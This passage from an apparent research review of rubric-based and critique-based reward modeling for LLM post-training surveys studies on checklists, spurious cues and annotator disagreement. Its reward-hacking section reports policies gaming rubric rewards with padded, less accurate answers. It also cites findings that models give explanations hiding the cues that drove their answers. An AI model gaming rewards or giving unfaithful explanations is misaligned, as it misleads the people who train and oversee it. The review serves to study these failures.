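*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds reinforcement learning to this design. Rubric-ARM alternates between training the judge and training the rubric writer, and rewards both when the judge's verdict matches the label. The rubric writer never sees the responses, so it can't put the answer in the rubric. But if longer responses usually win, it can still learn to include "a thorough explanation" as a criterion.

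*CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to score each response separately from 0 to 10. The model writes its criteria before it sees any response, so it scores all responses to a prompt against the same list. In training, it writes four sets of criteria for each prompt and uses each set to score the preferred response twice and the other response twice. Each score for the preferred response is compared with each score for the other, and the set's reward is the share of these comparisons that the preferred response wins. For example, if the preferred response scores 8 and 6 and the other scores 7 and 5, the preferred response wins three of the four comparisons and the reward is 0.75.

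*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) derives checklists from flawed answers. Four small models answer each of 130,000 prompts, and a 72-billion-parameter model lists the ways the answers could fail as checklist items, each with an importance weight from 0 to 100. The larger model then scores new responses on every item, averaging 25 scores to reduce noise, and a program checks items such as required keywords. The weighted averages determine which response in each pair is preferred, and the researchers train a policy on these pairs with DPO.

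### What the comparisons isolate

These experiments vary different parts of the process. In each row of this table, the models or training data stay largely the same while one part changes:

| System | What the researchers added | Test | Before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CE-RM, before any training | Writing criteria before scoring | RM-Bench | 79.8 → 81.5 |
| | The same criteria for every response | RM-Bench | 81.5 → 83.0 |
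| Checklists | A checklist for the model that labels the training pairs | InFoBench | 76.1 → 84.1 |
| Rubric-RM | Training on the filtered rubrics | average of ten tests | 57.7 → 70.1 |
| Rubric-ARM | Reinforcement learning for both models | average of ten tests | 70.1 → 74.8 |

The checklist result is about the trained policy, which scored 78.1 on InFoBench before this training. Training on the large model's preferences without a checklist made the policy slightly worse. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the checklist's effect, because the checklist version also used programs to check some items. On AlpacaEval, a policy trained with a scalar reward model from Skywork outscored the checklist policy 44.8 to 36.2, so the paper's title overstates its results.

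Five of the ten tests behind the averages measure how well a judge detects whether responses follow instructions, where rubrics have an obvious advantage. Liu and colleagues also tested commercial models, comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's judgments with and without rubrics written by GPT-4.1 Mini. The rubrics raised accuracy from 13.2% to 42.5% on exact instructions, but only from 70.3% to 71.4% on HelpSteer3's human preferences. On easy chat questions, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 79.6%.

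The same test of exact instructions also strongly affects Rubric-ARM's average. Training the rubric writer before the judge lowered the average from 74.8 to 72.4, and more than 70% of that drop came from this test.

In CE-RM, training with more sets of criteria seems to help. The model averaged 74.4 over five benchmarks with two sets per prompt and four evaluations of each response, and 77.4 with four sets and two evaluations. Both versions generated about the same number of outputs per prompt, so the gain probably doesn't come from extra training data.

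None of these comparisons isolates the value of human critiques. Viswanathan and colleagues came closest by testing whether seeing flawed answers helps a model write a checklist. In a manual check of 50 prompts, they preferred the checklists based on flawed answers 56% of the time and those written from the prompt alone 38% of the time. This suggests that concrete examples of failure help, but no person had explained what was wrong with the answers.

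Researchers could adapt OpenRubrics to test directly whether critiques improve rubrics. They would give one rubric writer the HelpSteer3 pairs and labels, give a second the annotators' critiques as well, and keep everything else the same. If the second writer's rubrics better predicted held-out preferences, the difference would come from the critiques.

### What a list leaves out

The grapes rubric gives full marks to this answer: "Grapes can poison dogs, so give him raisins instead. Call a vet if he has eaten any grapes." Raisins are just as dangerous, but the annotator had no reason to mention them because neither response did.

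AutoLibra's metrics have similar gaps. On Sotopia, they left out following social rules and maintaining relationships, which experts had chosen as criteria. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to how rarely such behaviour comes up. On WebVoyager, a web-browsing benchmark, the metrics missed trouble interpreting images, which accounted for 25% of the failures in an earlier expert analysis. AutoLibra works only from text, so more text comments probably wouldn't reveal this problem.

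A weighted sum also ignores how criteria affect one another. "A few grapes are fine. Call a vet if he eats a whole bunch" scores 0.375, while "I'm not sure, so don't give him any yet" scores 0, although the second answer is safer. Advice about when to call a vet is worth much less if it follows the claim that a few grapes are fine.

OpenRubrics partly avoids this by having a judge, Rubric-RM, read the whole rubric and compare the responses without a fixed formula. In one example, a user asks for a character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two other judges choose the longer response, but Rubric-RM rejects it for breaking the length rule before considering its imagery. The drawback is that nobody can calculate the verdict from the individual criteria.

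Some judgements, such as which of two poems is more moving, are hard to turn into criteria. On WritingPreferenceBench, Rubric-ARM picked the preferred piece of writing 63.2% of the time. This was the best result among the judges Xu and colleagues tested, but guessing would get 50%.

Hu and colleagues let their judge adjust a score for something the criteria don't cover. This can help a good response that would otherwise score too low, but it also brings back the kind of unexplained judgement that a rubric is meant to replace.

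### Policies that satisfy the rubric without improving

Training on rubric-based rewards can produce real improvements. With Rubric-ARM as the reward, a 7-billion-parameter policy improved from 72.5% to 76.2% on the strictest measure of IFEval, where programs check whether answers follow exact instructions. It is harder to check whether a medical answer has improved, because a longer answer can meet more criteria and still be worse.

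In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this with policies trained on medical and science questions. The training reward came from a verifier, the model that checks each criterion. Three stronger models then checked the same criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured how much of the policy's newly earned credit all three rejected.

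| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

GPT-4o mini's mistakes thus became a larger part of what the policy learned. With either verifier, the most common mistake was to accept an answer that met only part of a multi-part criterion. Splitting "Says that grapes can poison dogs and lists the symptoms" into two criteria would prevent some of these errors.

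A better verifier doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger models compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The three models chose the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness.

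The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, while only 8.6% depended on checking that claims were true or that something was absent. A policy can get most of the reward by adding facts, warnings and formatting. This explanation is based on correlations. The judges without a rubric could also be biased, but three models from different companies agreed on the direction of every change.

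*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a similar result for clinical consultations, where the trained policy wrote four times as much as the untrained policy. Judging without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained policy in about two thirds of pairs and another in nearly all. In science the two judges disagreed, and in dialogue and writing both preferred the trained policy. The damage therefore depends on the task and the criteria.

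Human critiques might produce better-balanced rubrics because they often point out faults. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark for which physicians wrote the criteria, 22.5% of the weight depends on correctness or on leaving something out, which is well above 8.6% but still a minority. Nobody has trained policies on rubrics from critiques and rubrics from labels to compare how easily each can be gamed.

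One response to gaming is to add criteria with negative weights. Mahmoud and colleagues' formula handles them by giving credit when the undesirable property is absent:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, s_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-s_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

If developers add "Recommends another food that is poisonous to dogs" with a weight of −5, Response A still scores 1, while the answer about raisins falls to $8/13 \approx 0.62$. Viswanathan and colleagues use a more general safeguard. In early experiments, their policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so they gave every checklist a maximum-weight item that requires a direct response without irrelevant material.

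Developers can also stop training before the gaming gets worse. Mahmoud and colleagues compare how likely the policy is to write the same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. As the policy learns what the rubric rewards, the gap between the two probabilities narrows. With GPT-4o mini as verifier, the gap stopped narrowing around when the stronger models' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. But those models score with the same rubric, so developers can't use this signal to detect that the rubric is missing something.

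*Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that this leaves the rubric's defects in place, and repairs them before training. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights the criteria during training in response to the policy's errors. If the policy started recommending raisins, such a system could add a criterion that penalizes doing so, provided that the model revising the rubric could identify raisins as dangerous.

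## Can written reasons keep a reward model from learning spurious cues?

Developers who score answers with a rubric can leave length out of the criteria. A reward model trained on preference pairs has no list of criteria, and it will use length if length helps predict the labels. Critiques could prevent this by naming the qualities that decided each preference, but only if training limits the model to those qualities.

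### Why labels can't separate two features

Suppose that in every training pair, the preferred response is correct and long, while the other is wrong and short. A very simple reward model scores each response as

$$r = w_c\,c + w_\ell\,\ell,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and $\ell$ is 2 for a long response and 0 for a short one. Length has the larger value because a network can usually detect it more easily than correctness. The loss on every pair is then $-\log\sigma(w_c + 2w_\ell)$.

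The loss depends only on the sum $w_c + 2w_\ell$. A model that gives the preferred response a probability of 95% has a sum of about 2.94, whether the weight is all on correctness, all on length, or split between them. Gradient descent starting from zero changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so it reaches this sum at $w_c \approx 0.59$ and $w_\ell \approx 1.18$. When the correct response is the short one, the score difference is $0.59 - 2.36 = -1.77$, and the model gives the correct response a probability of 15%.

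Now suppose the annotators' reasons all mention correctness and never length. If developers take this to mean that length is irrelevant, they can add a copy of each pair with the lengths swapped and the label unchanged. The loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma(w_c + 2w_\ell) - \log\sigma(w_c - 2w_\ell),$$

which is lowest at $w_\ell = 0$, whatever the value of $w_c$.

| Training data | $w_c$ | $w_\ell$ | Long correct response beats short wrong one | Short correct response beats long wrong one |
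|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.59 | 1.18 | 95% | 15% |
| Labels and swapped pairs | 2.94 | 0 | 95% | 95% |

The reasons change the weights here only because the developers had a rule for turning them into new pairs. Hase and Bansal (2021) call such a rule an interpretation function in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* and point out that explanations can't constrain a model's weights without one.

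An auxiliary loss for predicting critiques has no such rule, but it can still help by strengthening the network's internal feature for correctness. If $c$ grew from 1 to 2 for correct responses, a model trained by gradient descent would give the short correct response a probability of 50%. If $c$ grew to 4, the probability would be 85%. Training on critiques can therefore make the right explanation easier to learn, although the labels still fit the wrong one equally well.

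### Earlier experiments with text classifiers

Researchers used written or marked reasons to train classifiers long before they used them for reward models. In *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had people highlight the passages that made a film review positive or negative. They then removed the highlighted passages from a copy of the review and trained the classifier to be less confident about the copy than about the original, which made the classifier more accurate.

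Andrew Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) worked from the opposite kind of annotation in *Right for the Right Reasons*. They marked the parts of an input that should not matter, and penalised the model if its prediction was sensitive to them. Applied to the reward in the example above, their penalty would be

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\partial r}{\partial \ell}\right)^2 = \lambda w_\ell^2,$$

which pushes the weight on length towards zero. In one test, they added grey patches to images of handwritten digits, with a shade that gave away the digit in training but not at test time. The penalty largely restored the accuracy that the patches had cost. But nobody can mark length or tone in a response the way they can mark a patch in an image, so the method is hard to apply to many of the cues that mislead reward models.

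Free-text explanations are easier to collect but harder to use. Hase and Bansal found no earlier study in which training a model to also produce explanations had improved its accuracy on the task itself. They then built an artificial task in which the label depends on whether one number appears more often than another in a sequence, and the explanation helps identify the two numbers. Models that could look up explanations of earlier examples scored above 95%, while models without explanations scored below 65%. When a second, irrelevant pair of numbers agreed with the relevant pair throughout training, explanations helped models choose the right pair "only in a narrow set of situations". On three real datasets, looking up explanations didn't help.

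Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the question most directly. They trained six language models with 140 to 774 million parameters to give an answer followed by a human-written rationale. In one task, the model has to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. The training data contain many spurious cues, such as the word "nobody", which tends to appear in contradictions. "Hard" test questions are those on which such cues point to the wrong answer. These are the results for BART-Large, one of the larger models, with 1,000 training examples:

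| Rationales in training | All questions | Hard questions | Gap between easy and hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 73.8 | 14.7 |
| Correct | 85.7 | 75.9 | 12.7 |
| Shuffled between examples | 84.0 | 71.3 | 18.9 |

Correct rationales helped a little and shuffled ones did not, so the benefit came from the rationales' content rather than from the extra training on text. But the reduction in the gap was about the size of its standard error. With more training data, rationales made several models rely more on spurious cues. Larger models usually benefited more than smaller ones from the same family.

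The kind of rationale mattered too. On a second task, commonsense questions, rationales for the right answer raised BART-Large's accuracy on hard questions by 2.2 points, while rationales for rejecting the wrong answers lowered it by 3.7 points. This could be a problem for critiques, which often consist of faults. However, many of the dataset's rationales against wrong answers barely address the question. In one, a rug is a bad place to get a dog because it is a floor covering.

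These models write the rationale after the answer, so the rationale can't influence the answer at test time. The experiments are therefore closer to using critiques only as a training target than to having a judge write a critique before its verdict.

### Planting a cue and then reversing it

The clearest tests in reward learning plant a known cue in the training data and reverse it at test time. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, did this with a simulated robot arm and two cubes. The arm should always handle the larger cube. In training, the larger cube is always red when the task is to pick one up, and always blue when the task is to place one in a bin. The test swaps the colours. Each task has 1,000 preference pairs, all with the reason "the cube is larger".

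Their method, ReCouPLe, uses a frozen language model to turn the task description into a vector $\theta$ and the reason into a vector $\psi$. A trainable network turns the robot's movement into a vector $\phi$, and the reward is $\phi^\top\theta$. ReCouPLe splits this into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

$$r = r_\parallel + r_\perp, \qquad r_\parallel = \frac{(\phi^\top\psi)(\psi^\top\theta)}{\|\psi\|^2}.$$

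It applies the preference loss to $r_\parallel$ alone. A strict version adds the penalty $(r_\perp(A) - r_\perp(B))^2$, which stops the remainder, $r_\perp$, from explaining the preference. A looser version only encourages a larger difference in $r_\parallel$ than in $r_\perp$. Both limit how much of the total reward $r_\parallel$ can make up.

Hwang and colleagues compared ReCouPLe with a model trained only on labels and with one that used the reason in an auxiliary loss. They gave the models either the cubes' sizes, colours and positions or only camera images. The table gives accuracies after the colour swap, in per cent:

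| Method | Pick, object data | Place, object data | Pick, images | Push, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 60.0 | 82.0 | 16.7 | 67.3 |
| Reason in an auxiliary loss | 62.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 81.3 |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63.3 | 80.7 | 43.3 | 92.7 |
| ReCouPLe, strict version | 82.0 | 94.0 | 70.7 | 98.7 |

The label-only model that worked from images did far worse than chance on picking, so it had mostly learned to prefer red. The auxiliary loss helped somewhat with images but not with object data. It helped more when the model trained on images from four tasks, raising accuracy on picking from 53.3% to 80.7%. The strict version of ReCouPLe reached 96.0% in the same setting.

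Most of ReCouPLe's gain comes from restricting the remainder so that nothing but size can explain the preference, rather than from learning that size matters. Without that restriction, average accuracy on the two tasks with object data fell from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the label-only model's 71%.

The reason still doesn't show the network what "larger" looks like. If the larger cube were red in every task, the network could represent redness along $\psi$ and satisfy every part of the loss. Training on tasks with opposite colours makes that harder, because size is the simplest feature that fits them all. The label-only model, trained on the same tasks, did worse, so the reason helps the network use the variation. But Hwang and colleagues report no version of ReCouPLe trained on a single task, so it is unclear whether the method would work with a cue that never varies. Length in preference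 data may be close to such a cue.

Reasons for only some of the pairs may be enough. With reasons on a quarter of the pairs, the strict version still scored 78.3% on picking. When trained on only 200 pairs per task, all with reasons, it scored 73.3%, while the label-only model scored 69.3% with 2,000. On placing, the strict version with 200 pairs did slightly worse than the label-only model with 2,000.

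The strict version suits these tasks because one feature decides every preference. In another test, Hwang and colleagues planted a background colour and used four or five different reasons per task. The looser version did best, scoring 79.3% and 90.0% on the two tasks after the colours were reversed, compared with 36.7% and 22.7% from labels alone. A program supplied the reasons in all these tests, so they were always true. Human annotators would sometimes give a wrong reason, and the strict penalty would then suppress the right one.

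### A planted cue in written answers

Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on mathematics answers in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, using a 7-billion-parameter judge, Con-J. Like Mahan and colleagues' DPO judges, Con-J learns from pairs of its own right and wrong judgements. The model writes some of these after being given a hint that one answer or the other is better, so every preference pair can supply both a right and a wrong judgement.

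Ye and colleagues planted cues in pairs of answers where the correct answer was always the preferred one. For a format cue, they had GPT-4o rewrite the correct answer in everyday language and the wrong one in formal mathematical language. For a length cue, they added a summary with no new information to the end of the correct answer. They varied the share of training pairs with the cue, and reversed the cue in the test.

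On the reversed test, Con-J did much better than a version trained to give only a verdict once more than 20% of the training pairs had the format cue, or more than a third had the length cue. It also did better than a scalar model trained on the same biased data. The paper plots these accuracies without listing them, so the exact size of the advantage is unclear. On ordinary test pairs, the judges with and without rationales did about equally well, so a benchmark without a reversed cue would not have shown the benefit.

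A pretrained model, not a human annotator, wrote these rationales. It already associated good mathematics with correct calculations, and writing the rationales probably helped the judge keep using that association. This would help less if the pretrained model had the same bias as the labels or couldn't identify the right answer. Human critiques could supply missing facts, but Con-J doesn't test this.

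### Changing the responses to match the reasons

The swapped pairs in the two-feature example follow the method in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. If mushrooms have six features and someone names only one, a single comparison can yield up to 31 new pairs, because each combination of the other five can be swapped. In simulations, the method needed fewer comparisons than labels alone to learn an accurate reward, and its advantage was largest when only one feature mattered.

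The researchers also ran a study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question. Those who described the important features did not take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration than those who only chose between mushrooms, but groups of 12 are too small to rule out a moderate increase in effort. The participants were also told how to calculate a mushroom's value, so they didn't have to work out their own reasons. Because the comparisons were random, no spurious cue consistently went with the better mushroom. The study supports the claim that reasons reduce the amount of data needed, but does not test whether they protect against a spurious cue.

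It is difficult to change one quality of a written response without changing others. CROME, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to approximate such a change. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for a question, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version.

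A rewrite that improves accuracy may also make the answer longer, so these pairs could teach the model to like length. CROME counters this by attaching both answers to an unrelated question and labelling them a tie. For the grapes pair, the question might be how to change a bicycle tyre. Both responses are now useless, so A's bullet points should earn it nothing. The loss for a tie is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

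where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. It is lowest when the scores are equal.

With written reasons, developers don't have to know in advance which cues to remove, which is a big advantage over marking the cues by hand. But a reward model could learn to score all irrelevant answers equally and still prefer longer answers among the relevant ones.

Srivastava and colleagues trained CROME on UltraFeedback and compared it with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that compares two responses, CROME scored 87.8% on RewardBench, RRM 82.5% and an ordinary model 81.2%. The largest gain over RRM was on safety, where CROME scored 87.1% and RRM 74.7%.

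reWordBench tests robustness by paraphrasing RewardBench's questions and answers or adding irrelevant text and code. In relative terms, CROME's accuracy was 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench, and RRM's was 21.5% lower. CROME beat RRM on most of the individual changes, but much of its lead seems to come from being more accurate in general. In a version that scores each response separately, CROME did 3.3 points worse than RRM on the trick questions in Chat Hard.

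Nobody has yet replaced Gemini's list of qualities with the ones human annotators mention. HelpSteer3's critiques would make that possible, and the comparison would show whether people identify qualities that a language model misses.

### Does the critique decide the verdict?

A judge can write critiques and still rely on a spurious cue, in at least three ways:

- *The critique repeats the cue.* The judge prefers the longer response and gives its thoroughness as the reason. Critiques about style also become more common after outcome-only training.
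- *The critique doesn't affect the verdict.* The judge correctly describes an error but chooses by length anyway.
- *The critique hides the cue.* The judge is drawn to the longer response and then describes it as more accurate.

Con-J sometimes gave verdicts that its rationales didn't support. In one example, soldiers have to build 2,000 metres of line and have averaged 350 metres a day for three days. One answer wrongly gives the remaining length as 1,400 metres, and the other correctly gives 950. Con-J chose the correct answer, but its rationale described the wrong one as "straightforward and accurate" and never mentioned the mistake. GPT-4o's ratings of five versions of Con-J suggest that, as training continued, the rationales became more correct but matched the verdicts less well. Ye and colleagues suspect this happened because the training labels cover only the verdicts.

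A language model's explanation can also sound plausible but leave out a cue that influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often switched to A on the next question and gave reasons for it without mentioning the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the final answer changed. The effect varied widely between tasks, and on some the answers depended little on the written reasoning.

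Changing only the critique and checking whether the verdict changes isn't enough to test a judge. If researchers insert the false claim that grapes are safe for dogs, a good judge should ignore it, which would make its critiques look as if they had no effect. A judge that relies on length but writes critiques about accuracy would pass, because its verdict does follow from its critique.

Changing the cue and the critique separately can tell these cases apart. Let $x$ be a pair in which the correct response is longer, and $x'$ the same pair with the lengths reversed and the content otherwise unchanged. Let $c$ and $c'$ be the critiques the judge writes for them, and $v$ the probability that it chooses the correct response. The total effect of the cue then has two parts:

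$$v(x,c) - v(x',c') = \underbrace{v(x,c) - v(x',c)}_{\text{directly on the verdict}} + \underbrace{v(x',c) - v(x',c')}_{\text{through the critique}}.$$

To measure the middle term, $v(x',c)$, researchers insert the critique of the original pair into the judge's output for the edited one. These invented results for the grapes pair show what each kind of judge would look like:

| Judge | $v(x,c)$ | $v(x',c)$ | $v(x',c')$ | Critique of the edited pair |
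|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores length | 95% | 95% | 95% | "B is wrong about grapes." |
| Critique doesn't affect the verdict | 95% | 20% | 20% | "B is wrong about grapes." |
| Critique repeats the cue | 95% | 95% | 20% | "B is more thorough." |
| Critique hides the cue | 95% | 95% | 20% | "B is more accurate." |

The inserted critique has to be true of both versions, so a critique that mentions A's bullet points wouldn't work if the edit removes them. Researchers would also need to sample several critiques for each version, because a judge's verdict can vary even when nothing has changed. For a scalar reward model that used critiques only in training, researchers can measure only the total effect, by editing the responses and comparing the scores.

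The remedy would depend on the results. If length affects the verdict through the critique, the judge needs better critiques or training pairs in which length and correctness favor different responses. If length affects the verdict directly, developers could have a second model choose a response from the critique alone. That would prevent the direct effect, but the second model couldn't detect an error that the critique missed. Ross and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such two-step systems were less accurate than models that produce the answer and explanation together.

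## Using written reasons to model disagreement between annotators

Tests for spurious cues assume that each pair has one right verdict, but annotators often disagree about which response is better. Suppose one annotator picks Response A in the grapes pair and another picks Response B. A scalar reward model treats these two labels as a tie, because its loss is lowest when both responses get the same score. Two annotators who saw no difference and chose at random could produce the same labels, so the model can't distinguish sharp disagreement from indifference.

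Written reasons can show why annotators disagree. Suppose two annotators compare answers about whether dogs can eat grapes. The first prefers answer A, which says they can't, and the second prefers answer B, which says they can. If the second annotator's reason is "Grapes are harmless to dogs", the vote rests on a mistake and developers can drop it. If the reason is "B is dangerously wrong", the annotator probably clicked the wrong button.

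Other splits don't depend on a mistake. Suppose Response B were instead a short, correct answer: "No. Grapes can poison dogs." The first annotator still prefers A because it tells the owner to call a vet, but the second prefers B. The labels would be the same whichever of these reasons the second annotator had:

| Second annotator's reason | Source of the split | What developers could do |
|---|---|---|
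| "Vomiting isn't a sign of grape poisoning, so A is wrong." | An error, since vomiting is a common sign | Drop the vote |
| "The dog hasn't eaten any, so she doesn't need a vet." | An unclear prompt, which doesn't say either way | Train the policy to ask or to cover both cases |
| "She only asked whether grapes are safe." | A different reading of the question | Keep both votes |
| "Short answers are better, because people stop reading." | Different values | Keep both votes |

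### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of responses. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers counted a pair as split if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had a strong preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were split.

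They then read samples of the split pairs and assigned one or more causes to each:

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Which kind of refusal is better | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
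| What the model is capable of | 4% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Length was the most common cause of disagreement between annotators. Some people want more detail than others, so a reward model that ignores length altogether to avoid a spurious cue will miss a real preference. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in at most a quarter of the pairs they disagreed on.

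Ordinary reward models don't capture disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues trained some models on majority votes and others on every individual vote. Both kinds favoured one response about as strongly on pairs that split annotators as on pairs where annotators agreed. Training on individual votes should in principle bring the two responses' scores closer together on split pairs, but on a new pair the model has to predict from the text alone that people will disagree.

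A language model acting as a judge declared a winner about as often when MultiPref's annotators were split (73.8% of pairs) as when they clearly agreed (73.1%). When annotators were split between a response that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A policy trained on such judgments would learn to comply even where many people would prefer a refusal.

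### Datasets with annotators' own words

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. The participants described their values and wrote instructions for how an AI should behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, rated the responses, and wrote comments on each conversation that averaged 29 words.

Most PRISM participants agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their values, rating the importance of this at 54 on average, with a standard deviation of 26. But PRISM can't show how people split over the same responses, because participants wrote their own prompts. Their comments also cover a whole conversation instead of explaining a single choice.

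*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a dataset that fills both gaps. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them. At least ten people judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts.

The dataset also addresses an earlier problem. Disagreement between annotators can only appear if the responses differ in the relevant way. Suppose someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and every candidate answer is secular. An annotator who would prefer a religious answer can't vote for one, so the votes may agree even when the annotators' preferences differ. When Zhang and colleagues at Meta sampled four answers from each of 21 models, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no answer that expressed traditional values, or none that put economic and physical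 security first. So for Community Alignment, they had a model write several responses together, with instructions to represent diverse values.

### Predicting a split instead of a winner

A reward model can predict how the votes will be distributed. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues treat each response's reward as a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The difference between two rewards is then

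$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big),$$

where the correlation $\rho$ is higher in training when more annotators called the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and anything beyond that counts as a vote for one side.

Suppose two pairs both have $\mu_A = \mu_B$, but the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5 for the first pair and 2 for the second. The model predicts 68% ties and 16% of the votes for each response in the first pair, and 20% ties and 40% for each response in the second. A Bradley–Terry model would give A a 50% chance in both cases.

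On held-out pairs, this model matched a Bradley–Terry model's accuracy, at about 66% on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. It was better at detecting disagreement. Given one pair that strongly split annotators and one they agreed on, it identified the split pair 61.5% of the time on MultiPref and 58.2% on HelpSteer2, compared with 45.8% and 48.2% for the Bradley–Terry model, which is slightly worse than guessing. A classifier that predicts the spread of annotators' ratings reached 64.8% on HelpSteer2. These results are modest, and because none of the models uses written reasons, they can't predict what annotators will disagree about, only that they will disagree.

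Written reasons could supply a criterion $z$, such as brevity, for the model to take as an additional input:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,z) - r(x,B,z)\big).$$

If Response B is the short correct answer, A could score higher for thoroughness and B for brevity, so neither vote would have to count as noise. Developers could also use a description of the annotator as $z$. Either way, they would need to know which criterion or description fits a new user, and what people say they value in general may be a poor guide. Kirk and colleagues found that what participants called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for their choices in a conversation, though the design of the task may partly explain this.

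A generative reward model could instead write one critique per viewpoint and combine the verdicts:

$$P(l \mid x, A, B) = \sum_k w_k\, P(l \mid x, A, B, c_k),$$

where $c_k$ is the critique from viewpoint $k$ and $w_k$ is the share of people who hold that viewpoint. If a critique about calling a vet leads to A 90% of the time, a critique about brevity leads to A 20% of the time, and the two viewpoints are equally common, the prediction is 55% for A. Developers can then read the reasons behind the split.

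Sampling many critiques from an ordinary judge and counting their verdicts also gives a proportion, but outcome-only training pushes it towards 0 or 1. If 60% of annotators prefer A, a judge rewarded for matching a random annotator's vote gets an average reward of 0.60 by always choosing A, but only 0.52 by choosing A 60% of the time. Developers could encourage accurate proportions by having the judge estimate the share $q$ of annotators who would choose A, and setting the reward to $1 - (q - v)^2$, where $v$ is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 otherwise. In this example, the average reward is then highest at $q = 0.6$.

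### Explanations for divergent labels in language inference

Researchers have studied explanations of disagreement more closely in natural language inference, where annotators label a hypothesis as following from a premise, contradicting it, or neither. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023) introduced LiveNLI, a dataset of 1,415 explanations for 122 items, each written by the annotator who chose the label.

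In one item, the premise is a complaint about winter and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One annotator chose contradiction because the premise is about a different season. Another also chose contradiction, but reasoned that someone who hates winter probably loves summer. A third chose neither, because a person can dislike both.

Such differences were much more common than careless reading. Annotators disagreed about the main point in 28 items, while only six responses, on three items, came from annotators who had clearly misread a sentence. In about 13% of items, annotators gave the same label for very different reasons, so they can disagree even when their labels match.

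The explanations also differed from what experts had expected. Jiang and de Marneffe had earlier assigned causes of disagreement to most of these items without any explanations from annotators. When one of the researchers assigned causes again using the explanations, the two sets of causes agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30 (1 is perfect agreement). The causes in *Diverging Preferences* may also differ from the annotators' own reasons, because the researchers assigned them without asking the annotators.

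*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used explanations to separate errors from genuine variation. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained each label. At least a month later, they read everyone's anonymized explanations and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation.

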